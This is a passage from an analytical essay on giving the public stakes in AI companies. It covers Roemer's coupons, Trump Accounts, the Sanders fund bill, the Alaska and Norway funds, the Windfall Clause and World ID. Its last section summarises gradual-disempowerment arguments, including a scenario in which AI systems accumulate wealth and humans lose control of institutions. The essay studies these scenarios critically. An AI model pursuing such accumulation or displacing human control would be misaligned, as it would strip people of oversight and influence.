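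An AI fund could adopt that last rule. If a share lost its vote whenever a company or investor bought it, the cleaner could still raise money by selling, but the buyer would get only the income. The price would hardly fall, since investors have already paid billions for Anthropic shares that carry almost no influence.

Shareholders vote to elect directors and to decide who receives new shares. The 1971 law gave no shares to children born later. The amendments let a corporation issue new ones to shareholders' descendants, to elders and to people who missed the original enrolment, according to Chugach, one of the corporations. The board of another, Goldbelt, wanted authority to issue extra stock to shareholders aged 65 or over, according to *Sierra v. Goldbelt, Inc*. If 1,000 shareholders split $1 million in dividends, admitting 1,000 descendants on equal terms cuts each payment from $1,000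 to $500, so outside investors would have little reason to vote for it.

The ban also has drawbacks. About 20 years after the settlement, several of the large regional corporations were close to insolvency, and shareholders who saw trouble coming could not sell. Some shareholders had also waited two decades for the right to sell at fair value, and the amendments let their neighbours outvote them. The case for the ban is strong where shares represent ancestral land, but weaker for a stake in OpenAI, which most citizens would regard as money.

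### Roemer's coupons

John Roemer, an economist and political philosopher, looked for a way to let people trade shares without letting the rich collect them. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), he proposed a second currency, coupons, that could buy only company shares. He returned to the plan in *Equal Shares* (1996), in a debate with its critics.

Each citizen would receive an equal number of coupons on reaching adulthood. She would spend them on shares, which would pay her dividends in ordinary money and let her vote for at least some directors. She could sell her shares for coupons and buy others, but she could never sell either for cash or give them away. When she died, her shares and coupons would return to the state for redistribution.

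These rules would stop a billionaire from buying the cleaner's shares. If he offered her $10,000 for her shares in a chipmaker, the law would not recognise the sale. She could still swap shares in a badly run company for shares in another. Roemer (1993), in *Peut-il y avoir un socialisme après le communisme ?*, wanted to keep a share market because it puts pressure on managers to be efficient.

Companies could not raise dollars by selling shares to the public, so they would depend on credit from state banks and on a government scheme for exchanging coupons. Roemer considered this an advantage because it would let the state plan broad investment priorities. Public officials would then decide whether to provide the money that AI companies such as OpenAI now raise from investors.

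People would also look for ways to turn coupons into cash. Bactra Review's *A Future for Socialism* points out that Roemer wanted limits on international money flows mainly to stop this, and calls him too optimistic about the software that would police it. Ordinary dividends would also provide a simple way round the ban. If a company sold its data centres and paid out the proceeds, its shareholders would have converted their coupons into dollars. An 80-year-old would have a strong reason to buy shares in such a company, because her children could not inherit her shares. Wonnell (1998), in *Roemer and Market Socialism*, argues more generally that the plan would create perverse incentives for companies, shareholders and officials.

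Hahnel, reviewing Roemer's *A Future for Socialism*, objects that trading would still divide people into the dividend-rich and the dividend-poor. It probably would, since some people would choose better companies than others. But Roemer's rule about death would limit the damage to one lifetime, unlike an ordinary stock market. The cleaner could object that the scheme still doesn't let her pay off her credit card.

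### Personal accounts

Trump Accounts are a middle course, because their owners can withdraw the money eventually but not immediately. The White House sets out the rules in *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids*. The government puts in $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents ask for it. Other children can have accounts without that payment, and families, friends and employers can add up to $5,000 a year. Michael and Susan Dell have promised $6.25 billion, enough to give $250 each to 25 million children aged ten or under in areas that are not especially rich.

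The money must stay in broad American share funds that charge no more than 0.1% a year. Nobody can withdraw it until the child turns 18. After that, the account works much like a retirement account, and withdrawals before age 59½ may carry an extra 10% tax, with exceptions that include higher education and a first home.

That tax slows sales without stopping them. If the cleaner withdrew $2,000, she would lose $200 to the tax and could pay off $1,800 of her debt. She would save $396 a year in interest and give up $140 a year in returns, so she would recover the $200 within a year, not counting ordinary income tax. People with high-interest debt would still be the first to sell.

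Children who receive the same government payment would still end up with unequal accounts if some families add more money than others. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. If a family also adds $5,000 at the end of each year, the child has about $173,000, or 51 times as much. The White House says a fully funded account could reach $1.9 million by the time its owner is 28. That would require returns of around 15% a year, while American shares have returned closer to 10% a year on average over the long run.

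Anthropic and some of those involved in OpenAI's talks with the White House are among those who want AI stock in accounts like these. In an op-ed for The Information, *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, Scott Stanford says the best-known plans leave the shares with the government and never explain how a citizen would hold a stake or receive money from it. He is right about holding a stake but unfair to Sanders, whose bill provides for direct payments.

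The 18-year lock would be riskier for AI shares. A child whose account held only OpenAI shares couldn't sell them if the company began losing to a competitor, while an account spread across hundreds of companies would depend much less on any one of them. Letting owners swap one company's shares for another's, as in Roemer's plan, would reduce that risk without giving them cash to spend.

### How equal holdings drift apart

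Even a perfect ban on sales would not keep people equally wealthy, because some would reinvest their dividends and others would spend them. When nearly all income comes from capital,

yearly growth of a person's wealth = fraction of income saved × rate of return

Suppose three people start with $100,000 each and never sell a share. The first reinvests 40% of her income and spends the rest. The second and third each reinvest 80%, and the third also earns a higher return.

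| | Saves 40%, earns 10% | Saves 80%, earns 10% | Saves 80%, earns 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| After 30 years | $324,000 | $1.01 million | $1.56 million |
| After 60 years | $1.05 million | $10.1 million | $24.5 million |

After 60 years, the third person has 23 times as much as the first, even though nobody made a foolish choice. The first person is also ten times richer than when she began, so the problem is relative wealth and power more than hardship.

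The richest savers are likely to be in the third column. Trammell and Patel point out that some investments have fixed costs, such as the research needed to judge a secretive start-up, which are worth paying only if you have a lot to invest. Young companies also tend to grow fastest while they are still private, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

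People's wealth would also diverge because they take different amounts of risk. Someone who keeps all her money in safe bonds falls behind, and someone who bets everything on one company after another eventually loses it all. Trammell and Patel note that if everybody saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, nearly all wealth should eventually belong to those who take close to the amount of risk that maximises the long-run growth of their wealth.

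A public fund can fall behind in the same way. Suppose it owns 20% of all capital, earns 10% a year and pays half of that to citizens, while private owners earn the same return and reinvest 80% of it. The fund grows by 5% a year and private wealth by 8%. After 30 years the fund owns less than 10% of all capital, even though it has sold no shares. The public could keep its 20% only by accepting smaller payments or by receiving new shares.

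The drift is less certain than the arithmetic implies. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, challenges the claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. If people keep earning wages, those who spent their dividends will have income to rebuild their wealth. Trammell and Patel themselves acknowledge that AI might narrow the gap in returns by making it cheaper to pool small savings or to value start-ups. A critical commenter on their essay argues, however, that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital that index funds are slow to include, so people with equal stakes in today's companies might miss out on later fortunes.

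Besides taxing capital, Trammell and Patel suggest limits on spending. A minimum would make the biggest savers spend part of their wealth each year, so that their fortunes could not outgrow everyone else's. A maximum would stop poorer people from running down assets that they and their children will always need. Like a ban on sales, the maximum would be hardest on someone with an urgent bill.

They also favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. Roemer's coupons would go further by giving each generation an equal start. The $1,000 payments into Trump Accounts do a little of this, but only for children born before the end of 2028.

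## Who would administer the shares, and who would count as an owner?

Whoever runs a public stake in AI companies will hold most of the power that comes with it. The administrator's independence depends on who can appoint and remove the managers, who votes the shares and who can change the payout. Existing and proposed funds differ widely on these points.

| Administrator | Who appoints the managers | Who can remove them | Who votes the shares | Who can change the payout |
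|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry and central bank (Norway's oil fund) | The government | The government, within legal limits | The central bank | Parliament, in each budget |
| Independent commission (Sanders's bill) | The president, from lists by congressional leaders | The president, for cause | The commission | Congress, every year |
| A company's own foundation (the OpenAI Foundation) | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | The foundation | The foundation's board |
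| Individual accounts (Trump Accounts) | The firm running the index fund | The same firm, though owners can switch funds | The index fund's manager | Congress sets the withdrawal rules; the adult owner chooses when to withdraw |

OpenAI has not settled who would administer the shares in its Public Wealth Fund or who would count as an owner. Its proposal could lead to a politically independent fund, or to one whose managers a president could dismiss just before an election.

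A company foundation would be the quickest to set up, because OpenAI already has one. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the company's directors, held about 26% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. That is five times the stake Altman has discussed giving the public. The foundation's stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity, but its board chooses its own members, most of whom also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act if the foundation abandons its purpose, but citizens can't vote out its board members.

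### The Sanders commission

Sanders would have an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury Department, administer the shares. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the president would nominate seven commissioners for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and would have to choose them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for the chair, a labour representative, an AI expert and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the vice-chair, an experienced fund manager and a privacy expert.

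Under the bill, the minority party would have only a right to be consulted on the lists, and only for five of the seven seats, although Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the lists "bipartisan". A party that held the White House and both chambers of Congress would control every list. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but a president could fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents. The bill doesn't stagger the terms, so all seven might end at about the same time.

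The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several agencies who had similar protection while their lawsuits continued. If a president could do the same here, he could control half the votes at every large AI company by replacing four people.

The bill's rules against personal conflicts of interest are stricter. Commissioners, their spouses and their dependants could not own any part of an AI company the bill covers. Nobody who had worked for one in the previous two years could join the commission, and a commissioner who left would have to wait five years before taking a job or a board seat at one. This would block the most obvious way to reward commissioners for favourable votes. The two-year rule would also shrink the pool of candidates, since few people who understand frontier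 models well have spent the last two years outside the companies that build them.

The reporting rules contain what appears to be a drafting mistake. The commission would have to report each year on what each commissioner serving on an AI company's board had done there, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner. Other people would represent the fund on the boards, so the reporting requirement, read literally, would cover nobody. Congress could fix this by changing a few words.

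Congress, not the commission, would control the payout. The bill says that 5% of the fund's average value is "authorized to be appropriated" each year, which in American budget law permits the spending but doesn't provide the money, so Congress would still have to pass an appropriation every year. The Treasury secretary would also have some influence over the amount, because he would estimate the value of shares that have no market price, such as OpenAI's. Alaska has had a similar arrangement for decades.

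### The Alaska Permanent Fund

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other income from oil and minerals into a permanent fund. The state can invest the principal but not spend it. The amendment let the legislature decide how to use the fund's earnings. It did not mention a dividend, which legislators later created by ordinary law. The first payment, in 1982, was $1,000 a person.

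For more than thirty years the state calculated the dividend by formula, and politicians treated it as untouchable. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2016, after the oil price collapsed, Governor Bill Walker faced a large deficit and vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

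State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the formula was law and the money went to residents automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. The state constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for dividends coming out of it. The legislature must therefore appropriate money for the dividend each year, as it does for schools or roads, and the governor can veto that appropriation.

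Legislators have argued over the amount almost every year since. In 2024 they gave the dividend a quarter of the year's draw on the fund, or about $1,360 a person, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). They added an energy relief payment. In 2025 they wrote a flat $1,000 into the budget bill, as Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported. The governor can cut or delete such an item, but he can't increase it, according to Alaska Public Media (2025).

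In spring 2026, when oil prices were high, an Alaska House committee voted for a dividend of about $3,800, while Senate leaders held out for $1,000, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The final dividend was much closer to the Senate's figure. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists it as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief.

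Alaska's $1,000 dividend in 2025 bought less than a third of what $1,000 had bought in 1982. The fund behind it had grown to $83 billion, according to Fortune (2025), or about $112,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, so the dividend was about 0.9% of each resident's part of the fund. If Congress paid out the same percentage of Sanders's $7 trillion fund, each American would receive about $180 a year instead of $1,000.

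Alaskans still benefit from the rest of the money, which pays for public services in a state with no income tax, and a legislator could reasonably prefer a school to a larger cheque. But a poor family gains more from an equal cash payment than from the lack of an income tax. Fortune reports that some residents spend the dividend on holidays, while for others it is a vital supplement where groceries and gas can be very expensive.

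Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital well but does little to protect the dividend. A national AI fund could fix its payout in the U.S. Constitution, though three quarters of the states would have to ratify the amendment. It would be easier to pass a law that paid the dividend automatically, as Social Security pays pensions, so that Congress would have to vote to stop it. Either measure would protect only the income. Alaskans have no vote on how their fund uses its shares, and the governor appoints all six trustees who oversee it.

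### Norway's fund

Norwegians receive no dividend from their Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund. Its returns help pay for the national budget. In 2025 Reuters put the fund's value at $326,000 per person. A fiscal guideline lets the government spend about 3% of the fund a year over time, or nearly $10,000 per person at that value.

In Norway, parliament endorses the decisions that matter most for the fund's risk and return, along with the rules on responsible investment (Norwegian government, *The Government Pension Fund 2025*, 2025). The finance ministry turns these into a mandate, and the central bank, Norges Bank, buys the shares and votes them. The bank's governor answers questions from parliament's finance committee, as Bache did at a hearing in May (Bache, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, 2026).

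The ministry's most important tool is the benchmark index, the list of investments that the bank must broadly follow. The Norwegian government attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on that index, and the rest to the bank's own choices. If an American AI fund worked this way, politicians would decide publicly how much to invest in AI laboratories.

Norges Bank publishes how it will vote five days before each company's meeting and explains any vote against the board. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk at Tesla, where it owned a little over 1% of the shares. Norwegians could see how their fund had voted, but the package passed with more than 75% of the votes cast.

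#### Selling shares for ethical reasons

The fund has relied more on a second kind of pressure, selling a company's shares and saying why. A five-member Council on Ethics investigates companies, and until November 2025 it could recommend that the bank exclude them. The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports 88 exclusions on the council's advice in those years. By the end of 2025 the bank had excluded another 65 companies over coal without needing the council's advice.

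The rules on products, such as tobacco and cluster munitions, leave little room for judgment. The rules on conduct, such as serious human rights abuses, are harder to apply because the council has to find reliable evidence and then decide whether the company is closely enough connected to the harm. It has considered companies that supplied surveillance technology used in serious abuses. The connection would be harder to judge for an AI company whose customer uses a general model to select bombing targets, because the company sells the same model to schools.

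That question became urgent in 2025, after a public outcry over the fund's investments in companies linked to Israel's war in Gaza. Under the existing rules, the council might have recommended that the fund sell its shares in very large technology companies. IPE, a publication for pension investors, reported that the fund might have to sell some of its largest technology holdings. iTiger's *Norway Halts Sovereign Wealth Fund's Ethical Guidelines* named Microsoft and Amazon among the shares it might have had to sell.

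Parliament asked for a review, and on 7 November 2025 Norway's Ministry of Finance replaced the rules. Its *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the old list of offences but stop the council from recommending new exclusions. The council now passes its findings to the bank, which can raise them with the company, vote on them or sell the shares as an ordinary investment decision. The council does not publish these findings, as it did its recommendations to exclude companies.

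A government committee proposed permanent rules in October 2026. The council would remain independent and assess companies, but the bank alone would decide how to respond and would normally try persuasion first, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The bank would also have to consider whether excluding a company would make the fund less diversified or might provoke another government.

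In *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, Schjerva (2026) argues that this would make the American technology giants "too big to exclude". The committee sets no size threshold for the concern about breadth, so the bank would have wide discretion. He also thinks the rule on foreign reactions would reward threats. The committee's example is the American response when the fund excluded the bulldozer maker Caterpillar. A company from a small country would have no government powerful enough to protect it in this way.

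His paradox seems right to me, although the committee does have a problem to solve. Selling shares in a company that makes up 4% of a fund is a much larger bet than selling shares in one that makes up 0.04%. If the larger company then doubled in value while everything else stood still, the fund would miss a 4% gain, more than Norway's guideline allows the government to spend from it in a year. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asks whether a welfare state that depends so heavily on the fund's returns can still act on its principles. Americans who relied on an AI dividend would face the same question with far fewer companies to choose from.

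The committee says the public should continue to learn which companies the fund excludes and why, but Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* warns of less transparency and weaker independent scrutiny. Both could be true, because the bank might explain every exclusion but keep private the council's warnings about companies that stayed in the fund. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that a public consultation comes next, followed by a government proposal. Most of the anger so far has been about another recommendation, to allow investment in some makers of nuclear weapons.

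### When the owner is also the regulator

An American AI fund would create a conflict of interest that Norway mostly avoids. The American government would own shares in companies whose models it tests, whose mergers it reviews and whose software it buys. Norway's Oil Fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government rarely regulates the companies whose shares the fund holds.

A safety rule that lowered a company's value would therefore cost the government money. The government might also be tempted to treat companies it doesn't own more harshly. American Action Forum warns that AI companies could use the government's seat on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. A start-up with $150 million in sales would be too small to owe Sanders's tax, while the government would profit from the success of the start-up's larger rivals.

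The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advises governments to keep ownership and regulation separate. Sanders's bill would do this only partly. The commission would have its own members and funding, but it would sit inside the Treasury, whose secretary would write the tax rules, adjust the computing threshold that determines which models count, and estimate the value of the unlisted shares. An agency outside every department that regulates AI would separate the roles more clearly, as would a rule that the fund and the regulators could communicate only in writing, with the letters published after a delay.

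The payout formula can also help by steadying payments. Alaska limits its yearly draw to 5% of the fund's average value over five years, whereas the bill would average over the months of only one year. Steadier payments would reduce the anger a regulator would face for a costly decision. If AI companies made up only a tenth of a broader fund, a 10% fall in their shares would cut a $1,000 payment by only $10, even without averaging.

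Other safeguards limit what the owner can do. Norway caps its holding at 10% of a company's voting shares. A fund could also hold non-voting stock, or promise to vote with the board, as the government has at Intel. These limits would make it harder for officials to use the shares to pressure companies, but they would also reduce the public's influence. Publishing votes and separating the agencies would not reduce that influence, so a fund meant to give people a say should adopt those safeguards first.

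A small country that bought American AI shares would have Norway's version of the problem. Its regulators have no authority over the companies' home market, so owning the shares would not bias regulation there. But before the country sold the shares, or voted them in a way the president disliked, it would have to consider what Washington might do in response.

### Who counts as an owner?

Alaska had to decide who counted as an owner before it could pay anyone. Its first plan, in 1980, gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050 and someone who had lived there for a year, $50. Ron and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982 because a state can't rank its citizens by how long they have lived there. Alaska switched to equal payments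 for residents, including children.

Today an applicant must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. Some people with criminal convictions lose that year's payment. In September 2026 the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division introduced a process for people whose convictions courts had overturned. They may now qualify for dividends they missed.

The AI proposals draw the line in different places.

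| Plan | Who would receive a share | Roughly how many people |
|---|---|---|
| Trump Accounts, the $1,000 government payment | American citizens born from 2025 to 2028 | 14 million |
| American Equity Fund, 2021 | American citizens over 18 | 250 million |
| Sanders's bill | "the American people", details left to Congress | 350 million |
| Altman's token share, 2025 | Everyone in the world | 8 billion |

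The wording of Sanders's bill leaves it unclear who would count as an owner. The bill mentions payments to "the American people" and a decent living standard for everyone "in the United States", which are different groups. A Mexican nurse who has worked in Texas for 15 years is in the United States but may not count as one of "the American people". Only the first phrase covers an American who retired to Portugal.

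The bill's argument also applies to people outside the United States. Its findings state that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity". If people deserve a share because companies trained models on their writing, a novelist in Lagos has as good a claim as one in Vermont. If the payment is meant to compensate people whom AI replaces, a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American model has as good a claim as an American who does. Her government may not be able to tax the AI company's profit, because the company can book it in another country.

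The case for a national fund rests instead on power and consent. Congress can tax American companies and answers to American voters, and there is no world government that could do the same globally. A country that hosts data centres also bears some local costs, such as higher electricity prices. These are good reasons to start with a national fund, but they don't show that foreigners have no claim on it.

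Sharing with everyone in the world would make the payments very small. If Sanders's $350 billion were split among eight billion people, each would get about $44 a year, and the payout from 5% of OpenAI would be about 39 cents each. But $44 would raise the yearly income of someone living on $3 a day by 4%, while $1,000 would raise the income of an American making $50,000 by 2%.

A country could also keep its fund and give part of the returns away. Between January and May 2025, 56 Norwegians met in a citizens' assembly to discuss how the country should use its wealth. *The Citizens Assembly for Norways future recommendation report* proposes reserving a fixed percentage of the Oil Fund for investments in developing countries, and accepting higher risk and lower returns on those investments. Seven civil society organisations set up the assembly, so its advice didn't bind parliament. But the proposal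 suggests that people who have spent months thinking about a national fund may not want to keep all of it.

### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a global alternative in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. An AI company would sign a binding promise now to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. It would keep its shares, and the money would go towards the good of humanity as a whole.

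The promise works like an income tax whose brackets are set as fractions of gross world product, the total annual output of the world economy. In the report's illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

World product is now roughly $120 trillion, so the brackets begin at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion. A company that made $3 trillion in a year would owe

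1% × ($1.2 trillion − $0.12 trillion) + 20% × ($3 trillion − $1.2 trillion) ≈ $371 billion

That would be about $46 for each person in the world. OpenAI would owe nothing today, because even its revenue is well below $120 billion.

The promise is easier to make while large profits are still unlikely, because investors would object much more once the profits were in sight. A company that thinks it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of ever making $3 trillion in a year is promising, on average, less than $4 billion for that year, and it gains goodwill immediately. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that American company law gives directors enough freedom to sign, much as it lets them give to charity.

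Enforcement is the main difficulty. A company with profits larger than most countries' economies could afford to fight the contract for years, or move the profits to an affiliate that had never signed it. It could also keep profits low by spending everything on new data centres. The government best placed to enforce the contract would be the company's own, which might prefer to tax the money for its own citizens.

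OpenAI's history shows that a company can renegotiate a promise to share its future profits. From 2019 it capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. In the restructuring of October 2025, it replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The non-profit received its 26% stake and a right to more shares if the company's value grew more than tenfold over 15 years. That may have been a fair exchange, since a quarter of the company is worth a lot today and profits above the cap might never have arrived. But the company and its investors made the change as those profits came closer, and the people the promise was supposed to benefit had no say in it.

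The clause also needs an administrator. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would spend the money and how. A trust could pay everyone equally, buy vaccines or fund safety work, but any of these would require trustees whom billions of people had some reason to accept. Recipients would have a claim on the money the company gave away but no shares, so they couldn't vote on its decisions.

### World and the problem of paying everyone once

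Altman's token share would need a list of everybody alive on which each person appears only once, and no institution has one. Without it, a fraudster could claim a thousand shares under invented names, and AI makes fake identities much easier to create. World, the identity project that Altman co-founded in 2019 as Worldcoin, is an attempt to build that list.

A person visits an Orb, a metal sphere about the size of a football that photographs the face and eyes. The device checks that it is photographing a living human and turns the iris pattern into a long string of numbers. World compares this code with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, the person receives a World ID on their phone. They can later use it to prove to a website that they are one of the enrolled humans without revealing which one. World says the Orb deletes its pictures by default, and that several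 organisations each hold an encrypted fragment of the code, so none can read it alone.

World has also used a cryptocurrency it created to pay people to join. When it launched in July 2023, a new member in an eligible country could claim 25 coins, then worth about $50. The coins give no claim on OpenAI, and by the end of 2025 they had lost more than 90% of their peak value.

By the middle of 2025 World had verified more than 12 million people, about 0.15% of humanity. That is impressive for a private company that asks strangers to look into a metal ball, but at its average pace since the launch, six million people a year, it would need more than a thousand years to reach everyone. A guaranteed billion tokens would no doubt lead more people to sign up.

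Regulators in several countries have intervened. Kenya suspended enrolment within days of the launch, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there. Spain ordered a halt in March 2024, partly over complaints about children's data. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority stopped the company from paying for scans, because someone who badly needs the money can't freely refuse. That objection would apply even more strongly to a universal share of AI, since hardly anyone could freely refuse a scan if it were the only way to claim $10,000 of compute.

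In 2022 Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi reported in MIT Technology Review that recruiters for early trials in several developing countries had used deceptive marketing and collected more data than the company acknowledged. The company was still testing its system at the time and has since changed how it stores data. But people whose iris data is stolen can't change their irises as they would a password.

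In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sympathised with the aim but listed other weaknesses. People may live far from an Orb, and a manufacturer could secretly build a device that creates false identities. Members can also sell or rent their IDs, or hand them over under threat. The scan proves that a person enrolled once, but not that she still controls the account, so a gang leader who collected a whole village's phones would also get its tokens.

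Altman's two roles are also a concern, because one company he helped to found would supply the tokens and another would decide who was entitled to them. Anyone the Orb wrongly rejected would need to be able to appeal to someone independent of both companies.

A national fund doesn't need World, because governments already keep registers of births, residents and taxpayers. India's government has gone further and enrolled more than a billion people in Aadhaar, an identity system that uses fingerprints and iris scans, although some poor Indians have lost food rations when the machines failed to recognise them. A global scheme could accept national identities where they are reliable and use something like World for the roughly 800 million people who have no official proof of identity. It would have to guard against people claiming through both systems, and against governments inventing citizens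 to collect their shares.

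## Would ownership still protect people whose labour is no longer needed?

Shares protect their owner only while somebody enforces her ownership. If an AI company stopped paying a citizen's dividend, she would need a court to rule for her and officials to carry out the ruling. Several writers on AI and politics argue that after AGI, states would have much less reason to do this for ordinary people. The argument has four steps:

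1. Property rights last only as long as a state enforces them.
2. States have protected ordinary people partly because they needed their work, their taxes and their service as soldiers.
3. AGI could do the work, generate the tax revenue and replace the soldiers.
4. People whom the state no longer needed could then lose their property, or keep it only on terms that others set.

If this is right, even a well-designed fund or account might not be safe in the long run.

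### What states have needed people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways people influence large institutions. People control institutions directly by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do the work that keeps institutions running, so governments and employers have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. AI could weaken both kinds of influence without a sudden takeover, as companies and ministries found one by one that machines did the job better.

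Workers lose tax leverage when companies supply most of a government's revenue. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). Most of the rest came from people who worked and shopped. Suppose a government collects $90 billion a year from workers and $10 billion from companies. A general strike would threaten 90% of its income. If highly automated companies later paid $1.7 trillion and workers still paid $90 billion, the same strike would threaten about 5%.

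Drago and Laine's discussion of armies goes back to the Bronze Age, when bronze was scarce and only a small elite in chariots could have the best weapons. Iron later let rulers arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. Autonomous drones might reverse this by letting a ruler win battles with very few soldiers. Human soldiers can also refuse orders, while drones would refuse only if somebody had designed them to. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

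History supports the second step only loosely. Medieval lords depended on peasants for almost everything and still gave them few rights. Uganda badly needed its Asian minority, who owned most of the country's businesses, but in 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave them 90 days to leave and handed much of their property to his supporters.

Some people keep their property even though the state hardly needs them. Social Security pays more than 50 million retired Americans, most of whom no longer work. Foreigners own trillions of dollars of American shares, although they can't vote in American elections or serve on American juries. Courts enforce foreign shareholders' rights partly because the country wants more foreign investment. Citizens who were given shares would bring in no new money, so they could not count on that motive.

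Retired people are a better precedent for people whose labour is no longer needed. They vote, and almost every worker has older relatives or expects to grow old. But they live in a state that still depends on workers, so their example can't show what would happen once nobody's work was needed.

### Who would be left in charge?

Drago and Laine mostly fear what other people would do. Their term "intelligence curse" means that governments and companies that earned their money from AI would lose their incentive to invest in everybody else. Humans would probably still run these institutions, at least for a while, and could neglect the rest. Drago and Laine propose ownership as part of the remedy, through a public wealth fund with stakes in highly automated companies. They also propose constitutional duties on governments to meet basic needs.

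Kulveit and colleagues think the people at the top could lose control too. A chief executive who made every decision herself would fall behind a competitor who let AI decide. Governments and culture would face the same pressure, and changes in the economy, government and culture would speed each other up. People might keep receiving income from capital while losing influence over what the economy produces and for whom. State redistribution adds another danger, because a government that supplies people's income has leverage over them. A woman who lived on a dividend that an official could suspend might hesitate to join a protest.

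The AI researcher Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, also doubts that owners would stay in control. Landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, and within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance. Factories and railways overtook farmland as sources of wealth, and newcomers built most of them. Even if only 1% of the economy passed to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners would hold

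0.99ⁿ

of it after *n* rounds, or about half after 69 rounds. If newcomers took 50% each time, the original owners would have 3% left after five.

Beren expects AI systems to be the newcomers, which assumes they could build up wealth of their own. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. The new wealth would then go to other people, such as the founders of new companies. But the ban would not help shareholders understand a company whose managers relied on AI advice that no human could check.

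The aristocrats' history also supports the milder conclusion that owners can lose political power and still receive an income from their property, if the state keeps enforcing their ownership. Many British landowners lost their political power but kept their land, and the Duke of Westminster's family still owns large parts of central London. French revolutionaries took many nobles' land as well as their power. Beren himself thinks that almost everybody might live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

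*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That is a large assumption if people can still vote. If millions lost their jobs before AI could replace soldiers and officials, they might elect a government that slowed automation. Whether they could do so in time is uncertain, particularly if other countries kept automating.

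### Does oil wealth prevent democracy?

Oil-rich states are the nearest available test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes on workers. Ross's 2001 article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

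Countries are hard to compare because they differ in many ways besides oil. An autocrat who ruined every other industry would leave his country dependent on oil, and the oil would then look like the cause of the autocracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following each country over time, with data going back to 1800. They plotted resource wealth against democracy in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. More wealth went with less democracy in only eight countries and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main statistical test, across 163 countries, oil income went with slightly more democracy.

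In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data and reached a different conclusion. Most of the years since 1800 provide little evidence about oil, since no country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also took much of the profit in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, and by one estimate raised the government share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

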